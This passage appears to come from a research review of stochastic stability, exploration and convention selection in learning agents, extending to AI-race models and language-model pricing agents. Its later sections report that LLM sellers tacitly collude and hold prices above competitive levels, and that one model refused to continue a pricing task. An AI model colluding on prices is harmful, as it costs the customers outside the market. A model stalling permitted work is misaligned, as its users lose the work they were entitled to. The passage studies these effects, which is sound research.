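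The simulations support this explanation. Xu and Zhao compared programs that explored at random with programs that either tried only profitable prices, tried only the best response, or did not explore at all. The estimated drift stayed positive whenever at least one seller avoided unprofitable trials. If both sellers explored at random, the drift fell as αδ rose and eventually became negative.

A higher discount factor δ lengthens the wait. It reduces α(1 − δ), so ordinary learning moves the ratings less and the walk has more steps. It also increases αδ, so unprofitable trials restore more of the inflation and the drift falls. At the settings used in the 2020 pricing experiments (α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95), the two rates are 0.0075 and 0.1425. With δ = 0.5 and the same α, both would be 0.075.

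Slower learning makes the walk longer but weakens the inflation from unprofitable trials. At a discount factor of 0.75, the wait therefore rises at first as the learning rate falls, drops sharply around the point where the drift becomes positive, then rises again as the walk lengthens further. At discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, the wait only rises.

This model is an approximation fitted to data, unlike the theorem about the Nash state. The simulations give only the average wait, so Xu and Zhao had to assume that the length depends only on α(1 − δ) and that the step probabilities depend only on αδ and how the programs explore. The model is still useful for prediction, since it closely matched new simulations at settings outside the range used to fit it.

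It may also explain why Q-learning bidders in earlier simulations competed when the winner paid the second-highest bid, but kept bids low when the winner paid its own. In Xu and Zhao's theory, both auction formats lead to the same competitive outcome in the long run, but at very different speeds. Even when both bidders explored only by trying best responses, the wait was a single exploratory move under the second-price rule and more than 10,000 under the first-price rule.

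### Learners with memory that keep exploring

Meylahn and Schäfer studied prisoner's dilemma players who remember one round and never stop exploring. They wanted to predict when these players would use cooperative strategies more than half the time.

To make their prediction, they compare win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes a defection for one round and then returns to cooperation, with always defect. For each equilibrium, they find the situation where the Q-values of the two actions are closest. Random fluctuations can reverse a small gap more easily, so the equilibrium with the larger minimum gap should last longer.

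In the running example, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, this comparison favours defection. If exploration is very rare, two players who always defect rate defection at 10 and cooperation at 9, a gap of 1. Two win-stay, lose-shift players who have just cooperated rate cooperation at 30 and defection at 29.2, a gap of 0.8. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium here, but the players are likely to abandon it more easily than they would abandon defection.

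Setting the two minimum gaps equal gives a threshold for the discount factor, above which cooperation should dominate:

threshold = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε) × [2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}

When T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, the threshold is 0.71 at an exploration rate of 20% and about 0.54 (0.6/1.107) at 10%, and it falls to 0.43 as exploration becomes very rare. In that last case, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium at discount factors above 0.29, so between 0.29 and 0.43 the players can sustain cooperation but should still spend most of their time defecting.

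Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, running each from ten starting points for 200 million periods. They scored its predictions with the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes. Each F1 score combines the share of predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of actual cases that were predicted. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95.

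It is better at predicting the end of defection than the start of full cooperation. The score was about 0.95 when Meylahn and Schäfer asked only whether both players defected in more than half of the rounds, but it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 when they asked the same about cooperation. Near the threshold, the players often chose different actions, and even win-stay, lose-shift players who explore both defect in some rounds.

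The tests also cover only learners that explore and update a lot. Meylahn and Schäfer kept both the learning rate and the exploration rate between 10% and 20%, because at lower rates the starting point could still affect the results after 200 million periods. The score was 0.85 with both rates at 5% and 0.82 with both at 2.5%. These lower scores may reflect unfinished runs as well as errors in the formula, so the simulations do not show how well the formula works as exploration vanishes.

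The formula is a heuristic. It leaves out the learning rate and differences in the size of the fluctuations. It also requires that each strategy pair's share of time converges, which Meylahn and Schäfer only conjecture.

Their proof that the learners keep returning to certain pairs of strategies holds only for learning rates below an explicit bound. At the lowest discount factor in the simulations, 0.55, the bound is below 0.0004 whatever the payoffs, and it is lower still at higher discount factors. The simulations use learning rates at least 250 times the bound, so the proof does not cover them, though the learners may well keep returning to those pairs at these rates too.

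Even with these limits, the simulations show that cooperative strategies can dominate while learners explore at a rate of 10% or even 20%.

### Which rate goes to zero first

Theorists have reached opposite conclusions about memoryless learners in the prisoner's dilemma, depending on which rate they take to zero. Xu and Zhao find mutual defection as the exploration rate goes to zero with the learning rate fixed. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, find that cooperation can persist when the learning rate goes to zero and the exploration rate is fixed.

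In Banchio and Mantegazza's game, two players have two dollars each and can either cooperate by investing them in a shared pool or defect by keeping them. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If g is 1.5, each gets 3 dollars when both invest and 2 when neither does. If only one invests, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5.

In simulations, Q-learners in this game often went through cycles:

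1. Both programs cooperate. Their occasional trials of defection pay well, so its rating rises.
2. One program switches to defection, and the other soon follows.
3. Both now earn only 2. The rating of defection falls quickly because they defect in most periods, while the rating of cooperation changes slowly because they rarely try it.
4. Cooperation again has the higher rating, and both programs return to it.

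To analyze the cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza make the updates smaller and proportionally more frequent. Chance then averages out, and the Q-values follow a differential equation. They prove that if both programs start with identical Q-values, cooperation can persist when the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g = 1.5, this critical rate is about 42%. Below it, some starting points lead to a state where both actions have the same rating and the programs split their time between the two. At an exploration rate of 10%, the formula for this split implies that they favour cooperation about 97% of the time. Above the critical rate, programs that start out identical always end up defecting.

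These results do not contradict those of Xu and Zhao, because a limit can depend on which parameter goes to zero first. For example, α/(α + ε) goes to 0 if α vanishes first and to 1 if ε does. When the learning rate vanishes first, each exploratory move has almost no effect, and an unusual run of moves becomes ever less likely to push the programs off their average path. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the Q-values stay close to this path over any fixed stretch of rescaled time, but not that they stay there forever. When exploration vanishes first, each move keeps its full effect and the programs have unlimited time, so the rare events that end cooperation eventually happen.

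The differential equation also does not show how cooperation breaks down. Because it averages over both programs' exploration, programs that start with identical Q-values keep them identical. In an actual run, one program usually explores while the other does not, so their Q-values diverge. Xu and Zhao argue that this asymmetry can accumulate until the programs fall into mutual defection, which is hard to leave.

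New simulations of the same game tested the differential equation's predictions. Cutting the exploration rate from 10% to 0.001% made cooperation less common for values of g up to 1.6, although the equation predicts that less exploration produces more cooperation. Reducing the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 at this low exploration rate should have brought the simulations closer to the equation, but cooperation then appeared only when g was about 1.8 or more. With enough time, the programs reached mutual defection even at g = 1.87, where defecting against a cooperator earns only about 3.5% more than cooperating (3.87 versus 3.74).

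A real program has fixed learning and exploration rates, so neither limit describes it exactly. At a learning rate of 0.05 and an exploration rate of 10%, Banchio and Mantegazza's formula matches their simulations closely, and the programs cooperate most of the time when g is large. When exploration is much rarer and the run is long enough, Xu and Zhao's prediction is more accurate.

### When more exploration removes a bad outcome

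Exploration can also change which outcomes are stable. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which defection damages the environment. While the environment is prosperous, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator loses 1. Any defection degrades the environment, and both players then earn nothing until it recovers, with a 5% chance of recovery each period.

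The learners get a bonus for choosing at random. Its weight, η, acts like a temperature, since at an equilibrium they choose actions with Boltzmann probabilities at temperature η. With a discount factor of 0.9, Geng and colleagues find that the outcome depends strongly on this weight:

- At η = 0.5, there is a cooperative outcome and a defecting one, and only about half of the possible starting points lead to cooperation.
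- At η = 1.5, the defecting outcome has disappeared, and every starting point at which both players sometimes choose each action leads to cooperation.
- At η = 5.5, exploration is so strong that it undermines cooperation, and the players choose almost at random.

The model's equations explain why moderate exploration helps. If both players cooperate with the same probability, cooperation becomes the better choice once that probability exceeds about 48%, because losing the environment does so much harm. Exploration pulls the players towards cooperating half of the time, just above this threshold. With a discount factor of 0.5, players give less weight to the loss of the environment, and the threshold rises to about 64%. Exploration then cannot raise defectors' probability of cooperating above the threshold, and the defecting outcome remains at every value of η.

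Geng and colleagues also assume that policies change very slowly, so their learners follow average payoffs and never jump between outcomes by chance. As η rises, the defecting equilibrium merges with an unstable one and both disappear, so the learners can no longer settle into defection. In the stag hunt, both conventions remain, and the agents leave either one only through a rare coincidence.

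## Safe, unsafe and unfair conventions in populations of agents

Stochastic stability uses the agents' own payoffs and the way they explore to predict which convention lasts. Harm to anyone else doesn't affect the prediction unless it also reduces the agents' payoffs.

Suppose 20 agents pass work to one another, and each decides whether to check its own work first. Checking always gives an agent a payoff of 1.9. Skipping the check saves effort, but agents that check also reject unchecked work, so the payoff from skipping is 4 times the share of the population that skips. This is the stag hunt again, with skipping in place of hunting the stag. Suppose also that each unchecked piece of work causes a customer a loss of 10.

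| | Everyone checks | Everyone skips |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent earns | 1.9 | 4 |
| Harm to customers, per agent | 0 | 10 |
| Total for agents and customers | 38 | −120 |
| Exploratory moves needed to leave | 10 | 11 |

Skipping is stochastically stable because leaving it takes one more exploratory move than leaving checking. If the harm to customers were 10,000 instead of 10, only the second and third rows of the table would change, and skipping would still be stable. The method doesn't inherently select harmful conventions either. If the payoff from checking were 2.5, everyone checking would be the stable outcome, again regardless of the harm to customers.

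A small fine can reverse the selection. With a fine of 0.2 per skipped check, leaving the careless convention takes 10 exploratory moves and leaving the careful one takes 11. The fine can be far below the harm because it only has to move the tipping point by one agent. But at an exploration rate of 10%, a population that already skips its checks would take about 90 million periods on average to stop. The fine would fail if agents explored less when they earned more, as in Wang and Wu's model. If the resistance to each exploratory move equalled the agent's earnings, the total resistance to leaving would be 3.8 for the careless convention and 1.9 for the careful one. To reverse the selection, the fine would then have to exceed 2.1, and at that level skipping is no longer an equilibrium.

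### One mutant at a time

Agents may also imitate successful strategies instead of working out best replies. Under pure imitation, a strategy that nobody uses cannot return, so every state in which all agents use the same strategy is absorbing. Mutations, which correspond to exploration, bring other strategies back. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, showed how to calculate each strategy's long-run share when mutations are so rare that each mutant's strategy either takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears.

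The population then spends almost all its time with everyone using one strategy, and the analyst needs only one state per strategy. The chance of moving from "all use i" to "all use j" is proportional to

(rate at which a j-mutant appears among i-users) × (probability that a single j-mutant takes over)

The stationary distribution of this small chain gives the long-run shares. With two strategies, A and B, and equal mutation rates:

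share of time at all-A = ρ(A) / (ρ(A) + ρ(B))

Here ρ(A) is the probability that a single A-user takes over a population of B-users, and ρ(B) is the reverse.

These probabilities depend on how agents imitate. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use a common rule in which an agent compares its payoff with that of another agent and copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)). The selection intensity β measures how strongly payoffs affect imitation. Let D(k) be the amount by which A-users out-earn B-users when k of the N agents use A. Then

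ρ(A) = 1 / (1 + sum over i from 1 to N − 1 of exp(−β × [D(1) + … + D(i)]))

In a variant of the original 20-agent stag hunt, the share that determines an agent's payoff from hunting excludes that agent's own choice. With β = 0.1, a single hunter takes over a population of gatherers with probability 1.4%, and a single gatherer takes over a population of hunters with probability 4.5%. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage would take over with probability 1/20, or 5%. The population therefore hunts 24% of the time. With β = 1, it hunts in about one period in 100,000.

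Counting exploratory moves implied that the population would spend 100% of its time at Hare in the limit, because leaving Hare took 13 moves and leaving Stag took 8. Under imitation, one mutation is enough in either direction, because agents sometimes copy a strategy that earns less, and a run of such copying can carry a lone mutant's strategy past the tipping point. Since all the transitions then need the same number of mutations, the long-run shares depend on constants that did not affect the tree method's result.

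Mutation rates that differ by a fixed factor can therefore change the prediction, unlike in the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example with three strategies, each of which is an equilibrium if everyone uses it. The table shows the share of time the population spends at each in the long run.

| Payoff if everyone uses the strategy | 10 agents | 50 agents | 10 agents, second strategy mutates less | 50 agents, second strategy mutates less |
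|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 71.6% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| 2.5 | 6.1% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 0.4% |
| 4.0 | 22.3% | 91.8% | 3.2% | 91.4% |

In the last two columns, agents using the second strategy mutate at one hundredth the rate of the others. This difference makes the second strategy dominant in a population of 10 but has little effect in a population of 50. With equal rates, a population of 10 spends most of its time at the worst of the three conventions.

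The two methods can still agree. If one mutant can overturn the first convention but never the second, the population spends all its time at the second in the limit. Fudenberg and Imhof use this argument to recover Ellison's result for agents on a ring. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) extends their theorem to processes that have a single stationary distribution without being irreducible.

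### The race to develop AI

Han and colleagues apply the rare-mutation method to developers racing to build a powerful AI system. A developer that takes safety precautions needs W rounds to finish the race. One that skips them saves a cost c in every round and works s times as fast. The faster developer gets the larger share of each round's revenue b and wins the final prize B, while equally fast developers split both. An unsafe developer has probability p_r of losing everything it has earned. In each round, it also has probability p_fo of being found out and losing that round's revenue.

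Developers can follow one of three strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, or play safe in the first round and then copy the rival's previous move. In the main examples, a population of 100 developers races in pairs, with β = 0.1.

If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the revenue. The next table shows average payoffs per round from the prize alone, with s = 1.5 and B/W = 100.

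| Chance of losing everything | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | What prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 75% | 50 | 37.5 | 18.75 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 | Safe |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma at 60%, and at 75% it is a stag hunt in which unsafe development is risk-dominant. In both cases, every developer would earn more if all developed safely than if all developed unsafely.

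Two inequalities give the boundaries. Safe development pays developers more as a group when 1 > s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − 1/s

It prevails in the long run when it is risk-dominant, meaning that it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. This requires B/(2W) to exceed (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/(2W)), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, the boundaries are risks of 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe development prevails although safe development would give everyone a higher payoff. The conditional strategy doesn't change this in a short race, because a developer that switches after one round is already behind and still loses the prize. With more than two developers, this range of risks widens, since a single unsafe developer can win.

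In a race of a million rounds, by contrast, the prize hardly matters, and safe development usually prevails even where unsafe development would earn developers more. With c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, a 50% chance of discovery and a 20% risk of losing everything, two unsafe developers earn 1.2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each, but safe development is risk-dominant. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for example by monitoring developers less.

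That conclusion depends on measuring social welfare by the developers' average payoff, as Han and colleagues do. They also consider setbacks that hurt all the participants in a race, but the rest of society has no payoff in the model. In the long race above, unsafe development gains each developer 0.2 per round. If it caused outsiders more than 0.2 of expected harm per developer per round, society would do better with safe development. In the short race, counting harm to outsiders could likewise turn low-risk cases in which unsafe development looks collectively better into further cases of conflict, though the developers would behave as before.

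These results come from models rather than measurements of laboratories. Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the race were hard to obtain, and the 78% boundary depends on the chosen parameters. They also note that their model ignores the possibility that the race could take longer if carelessness is discovered. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all arms races, although laboratories can also share safety benchmarks or agree to share profits.

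### People in the race, and regulators around it

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a version of the race. An unsafe choice earned more right away and moved the player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. It also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

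Participants chose unsafe development about equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, so neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. With the same speed advantage, the 2019 model has a boundary between those two risk levels. The experiment used different payoffs and a shorter race, so it doesn't test that boundary directly, but its results don't support the boundary either.

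In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, players had nearly twice the odds of choosing unsafe development in the round after their opponent made an unsafe choice. Players who were behind in the race also tended to take more risks, although this effect was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions.

Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted an evolutionary model to the median behaviour. The best fit had weak selection (β = 0.01) and a mutation rate of 5%, so the simulated population usually contained several strategies at once. This is outside the rare-mutation limit, in which each mutant either takes over the population or dies out before the next appears.

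Other recent models include people who can influence developers from outside the race:

- In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal repeatedly with a developer and choose how often to monitor its system. Strong punishment makes safe development pay in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe strategies persist or even dominate.
- *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) replaces punishment with bad publicity. Safe development does not take hold if the reports are too unreliable, or if either following the media or developing safely costs too much.
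- *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a sequential game without evolution, in which a regulator sets minimum levels of safety investment and a weak requirement can backfire.

Users who can refuse a product give its developer a reason to prevent some of the harm it causes, but they need to know whom to trust. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) reports an earlier finding that safe development requires users to base their trust on how effective regulators are, and adds commentators who could supply that information. When language-model agents played users, developers and regulators in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), conditional trust instead seemed to make developers and regulators defect more. People who are harmed by a product but aren't customers can't influence its developer by refusing it.

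### Ranking agents by how well they spread

The rare-mutation limit is also a tool for comparing AI agents. *α-Rank* (2019) applies it to agents such as successive versions of the chess program AlphaZero. For each player's position in a game, the method imagines a population of m copies of one agent. A different agent then appears as a mutant and takes over with probability

ρ = (1 − exp(−αΔ)) / (1 − exp(−αmΔ))

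where Δ is the payoff it would gain over the current agent and α is the selection intensity. If Δ is zero, the probability is 1/m. The long-run share of time at each combination of agents is its score.

The method can handle cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, it gives each option a score of one-third, whereas Elo ratings, which give each player a single number, cannot represent that each option beats another. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library that includes the method, adds that it is easier to compute than rankings based on Nash equilibria. The method's scores depend on α, however. The theory behind them is based on the sets of outcomes that a series of improvements can never leave, and *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes that the scores match this theory only as α goes to infinity.

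An agent can score highly even if it is bad for the others. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a defecting mutant takes over with probability 9.6% and a cooperating one with 0.07%, so mutual defection gets a score of 98.5%. Harm to people outside the game would not change the score.

### Which divisions last

Vanishing noise can also favour an unequal division. In a second paper from 1993, Young applied his method to two groups, such as landlords and tenants, whose members meet in pairs to divide a sum. Each person names the share they want, and both get what they asked for if the demands are compatible. Otherwise, both get nothing. As in his first model, people respond to samples of past play, here the other group's demands. Any exact division can become a convention, but as mistakes become rare, the one that prevails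 is a Nash bargain in which the group that samples more of the past has more bargaining power.

Suppose, for example, that the groups divide 100 in whole units, and everyone values each unit equally. Members of group A sample 3,000 past demands and members of group B sample 1,000. At an equal split, a member of A will settle for 49 only if more than 60 of the sampled demands were for 51, because otherwise asking for 50 pays more on average. A member of B will do so after just over 20 such demands. The equal split therefore tends to shift in A's favour. At 75 to 25, members of either group give in only after sampling just over 40 mistaken demands for an extra unit, and no other division is as hard to upset. Group A ends up with three-quarters of the sum because it has three times as much information. The groups split the sum equally when their samples are the same size and they value the money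 in the same way.

The rules of bargaining also matter. In Naidu and colleagues' game, where both sides had to name the same contract, ordinary noise selected the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargain instead. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* combines theory with laboratory results, which together suggest that equal division is the most likely long-run norm among four candidates. The participants did not know what their opponents could earn, so a concern for fairness cannot explain the result. The experiment was too short to show long-run behavior directly.

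### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly had two agents from a population of 24 language-model agents each pick a name from a list of ten letters, shown to each in random order. Both agents gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. The prompt included the agent's last five interactions but did not mention a larger population. In all four models tested, populations settled on a single name, usually within 15 rounds.

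Some names won much more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. Agents with no history showed no significant preference, yet most populations of a given model settled on the same letter. In Llama 3.1, the bias first appeared in the third interaction, when agents chose M 56% of the time. It arose because agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M chose M 85% of the time, whereas an agent with the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time.

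Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias. More precisely, the bias is absent from an agent's first choice, but the individual agent still responds unevenly to history. A tester could find this by giving an agent different histories, without running a population.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also measured how many committed agents, which always use the other name, are needed to overturn an established convention. This is similar to counting exploratory moves, except that the same agents deviate every time. The share needed ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the convention. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. The researchers attribute the difference to exploration, because agents deviate more often from the weaker convention, much as in Bergin and Lipman's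 example.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may recognise the game and reproduce results from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models they questioned thought they were playing against one partner. Pairs that repeated their first successful name would have kept the population divided. Knowing the game also does not let an agent predict which name will win, or lead it to abandon an established name when a minority uses another. This is a good answer to the claim that the populations followed a memorised script, but it leaves open how much of the agreement comes from preferences the agents share from the start.

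In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found that conventions formed in 10 of 12 openly available models. Nine of those 10 were then tested with committed minorities of up to 40%. The convention was overturned in seven of them, at minority sizes between 20% and 40%, and survived in the other two. Every agent in these runs saw the ten names in the same order. When each agent saw them in its own order, seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Bin Tareaf concludes that agreement depends mainly on a shared preference for certain names, with some negotiation when agents don't see the names in the same order.

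The results also depended on the prompt. One model formed conventions in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agent's persona and in none when a table gave the same description. Another went from never forming a convention to always forming one when the persona was self-interested.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) recorded how four models respond to every possible history. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used these responses to simulate up to 100,000 agents without running the models. The two names agents could choose between were now a pair of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, only two had a different winning word when the network of contacts changed. With GPT-4o's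 responses, "she" won over "he" in every run with 10,000 agents when anyone could meet anyone, but "he" won in 95% of runs when each agent had only four fixed partners.

The position of the committed agents mattered even more. In a network where a few agents have many contacts, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 35% if they had the fewest contacts, 16% if they were placed at random and 3% if they had the most contacts.

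## Where the assumptions fail for deployed agents

Stochastic stability applies to learners that follow one fixed rule forever, explore independently and can eventually move from any convention to any other. Language-model agents may meet none of these conditions, and firms have begun to let them set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

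### Language models in the pricing market

Fish and colleagues placed two copies of GPT-4 in the market used in the 2020 pricing experiments, where sellers charge about 1.47 in the one-shot equilibrium and about 1.92 if they maximise joint profit. In each of 300 periods, each model received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with the notes it had written one period earlier. The models did not know the demand function and could communicate only through their prices.

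Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Over 21 runs with each version, both led to prices above the equilibrium in the last 50 periods. The average price was 1.69 with the second version and substantially higher with the first, which sometimes led to prices above the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues reran the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, and profit was 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

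They suggest that the agents avoid price cuts partly because they expect retaliation. With the first version, a rival's price change of 0.10 was followed one period later by a change of about 0.01 in the agent's own price, and about half of that change carried over to each following period. This average response is too weak to deter undercutting. A seller that drops its price from 1.80 to 1.70 for one period gains about 0.028 on a profit of 0.33 and loses only about 0.011 from the response. However, the estimate comes from ordinary play, and the agents might react more strongly to a sudden large cut.

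Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* whether collusion survives when sellers differ. They ran the open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in the same market, ten times per condition. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. They instructed patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient agents to use a factor of 0.

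| Sellers (patient unless stated) | Average price | Above the one-shot equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two, both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two, only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two, one with a smaller model (14B) | 1.78 | 21% |
| One language model and one Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% (never settled) |
| Three | 2.00 | 46% |
| Four | 1.63 | 23% |
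| Five | 1.51 | 15% (never settled) |

Keppo and colleagues report 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers because they compare every market with the two-seller equilibrium price of 1.47. The table instead uses the equilibrium price for each number of sellers, which falls to about 1.37, 1.33 and 1.31. Three sellers charge exactly the monopoly price for a market of their size. With four or five sellers, prices are much closer to competitive but still clearly above the equilibrium.

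In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from different companies in a four-seller market. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each its provider's cheapest model. Lee ran every combination 20 times, for 200 periods each. The equilibrium price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The collusion index is 0 at the equilibrium profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if prices change in at most five of its last 50 periods.

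| Four sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

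The GPT sellers earned little because their prices mostly drifted far above the monopoly level, not because they competed. The market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than uniform markets, but mixed markets as a whole were not. Lee cites a similar result from *Institutional AI* (2026), where pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of identical models when choosing quantities.

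Punishment does not seem to sustain the high prices in Lee's markets. After period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the period after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18% of the time. These figures include undercuts as small as one cent, so they may understate the reaction to a large cut. Still, Gemini sellers mostly did not retaliate when DeepSeek rivals charged about six cents less and earned more than they did.

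### Moves that can never happen

Exploration can take agents from one convention to another only if they can make the moves in between. A price floor rules out some of those moves. Fish and colleagues note that many commercial pricing programs let a firm set minimum and maximum prices. If both firms in the two-seller market set a minimum of 1.60, their programs cannot reach the equilibrium price of 1.47, however much they explore.

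Training can also rule out moves. When Fish and colleagues tested models, each as the only seller in a market, Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of three runs. One refusal included the objection that its advice could manipulate prices.

Some agents may also never explore. The next table shows what happens to the 20 stag hunters if only some explore and the rest always choose the better reply to the previous period's play.

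| Agents that explore | Can the population leave all-Stag? | Can it leave all-Hare? | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 20 | Yes | Yes | Nearly always Hare, if exploration is rare |
| 8 to 12 | Yes | No | Hare for ever |
| 7 or fewer | No | No | Whichever convention it reaches first |

In the last row, the starting point decides the outcome, however often those few agents explore.

For a language model, the sampling settings help determine which moves are possible. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short piece of text), and the software then draws one. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance, as in Boltzmann exploration, while at zero the software always takes the most likely one. Nucleus sampling, a common setting, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a chosen total. If the total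 is 95% and a model gives three prices probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%, the software keeps the first two and never draws the third.

Behaviour can be very uniform even without such a cut-off. All the models in Lee's experiment ran at temperature 1, yet all 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50. Other opening prices may still be possible, because if each seller had a 1% chance of choosing one, there would be an 11% chance that none of a model's 220 sellers did so.

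Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets also settled at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned about 0.034 per period. Any one seller could have earned about 0.54 by cutting its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00. Nearly every Gemini seller in the experiment changed its price at least once in periods 2 to 30, so these sellers did try other prices early on but still settled at 3.00.

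### Random prices and changes of policy

When a Q-learner explores, it changes its current price and updates a Q-value that affects its later prices. A language model with fixed weights can change its later behaviour only through its input, such as the recorded history or its own notes. Its prices can therefore vary at random indefinitely, even if the probability of each price given a particular history stays the same. A model that always picks the most likely token has no such randomness, but it can still set a different price when its notes change.

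Fish and colleagues tested the effect of the notes by returning to an earlier point in a run and replacing an agent's written plan. Inserting a sentence warning against price wars raised the next price by 0.039 on average, and inserting one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. They also erased the agent's other notes each time, so the inserted sentence may not account for the full size of either effect. But the two sentences moved the price in opposite directions, which shows that the content of the plan matters.

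The effect of a random price can also expire. Lee's agents see only the last 20 periods, so they then lose any earlier price experiment unless their notes still mention it. A Q-learner keeps the revised estimate until it tries the same price again. Two experiments 30 periods apart can therefore add up for a Q-learner but may have no combined effect on a language model. For such agents, the number of random prices is not enough to determine the resistance of a transition between conventions.

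### Copies that deviate together

The probability that several agents explore at once is the product of their separate probabilities only if they explore independently. Copies of one model sample their tokens separately, but the same news or faulty update may cause them all to make errors at once. Sellers who use the same vendor's software may change their prices together for similar reasons.

In the 20-agent stag hunt with an exploration rate of 1%, the eight independent moves needed to leave all-Stag coincide about once in 21 trillion periods. Now suppose that a shared fault makes every agent play Hare with a probability of one in a million per period. The population then leaves all-Stag about 20 million times as often, and the number of independent moves needed hardly matters. If other faults make every agent play Stag, the long-run share of time at Stag is approximately

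(frequency of faults towards Stag) / (frequency of faults towards Stag + frequency of faults towards Hare)

If faults towards Stag are ten times as frequent as faults towards Hare, the population spends about 91% of its time at Stag, even though independent exploration alone selects Hare. The share approaches 10/11 as exploration vanishes, provided the fault rates stay fixed.

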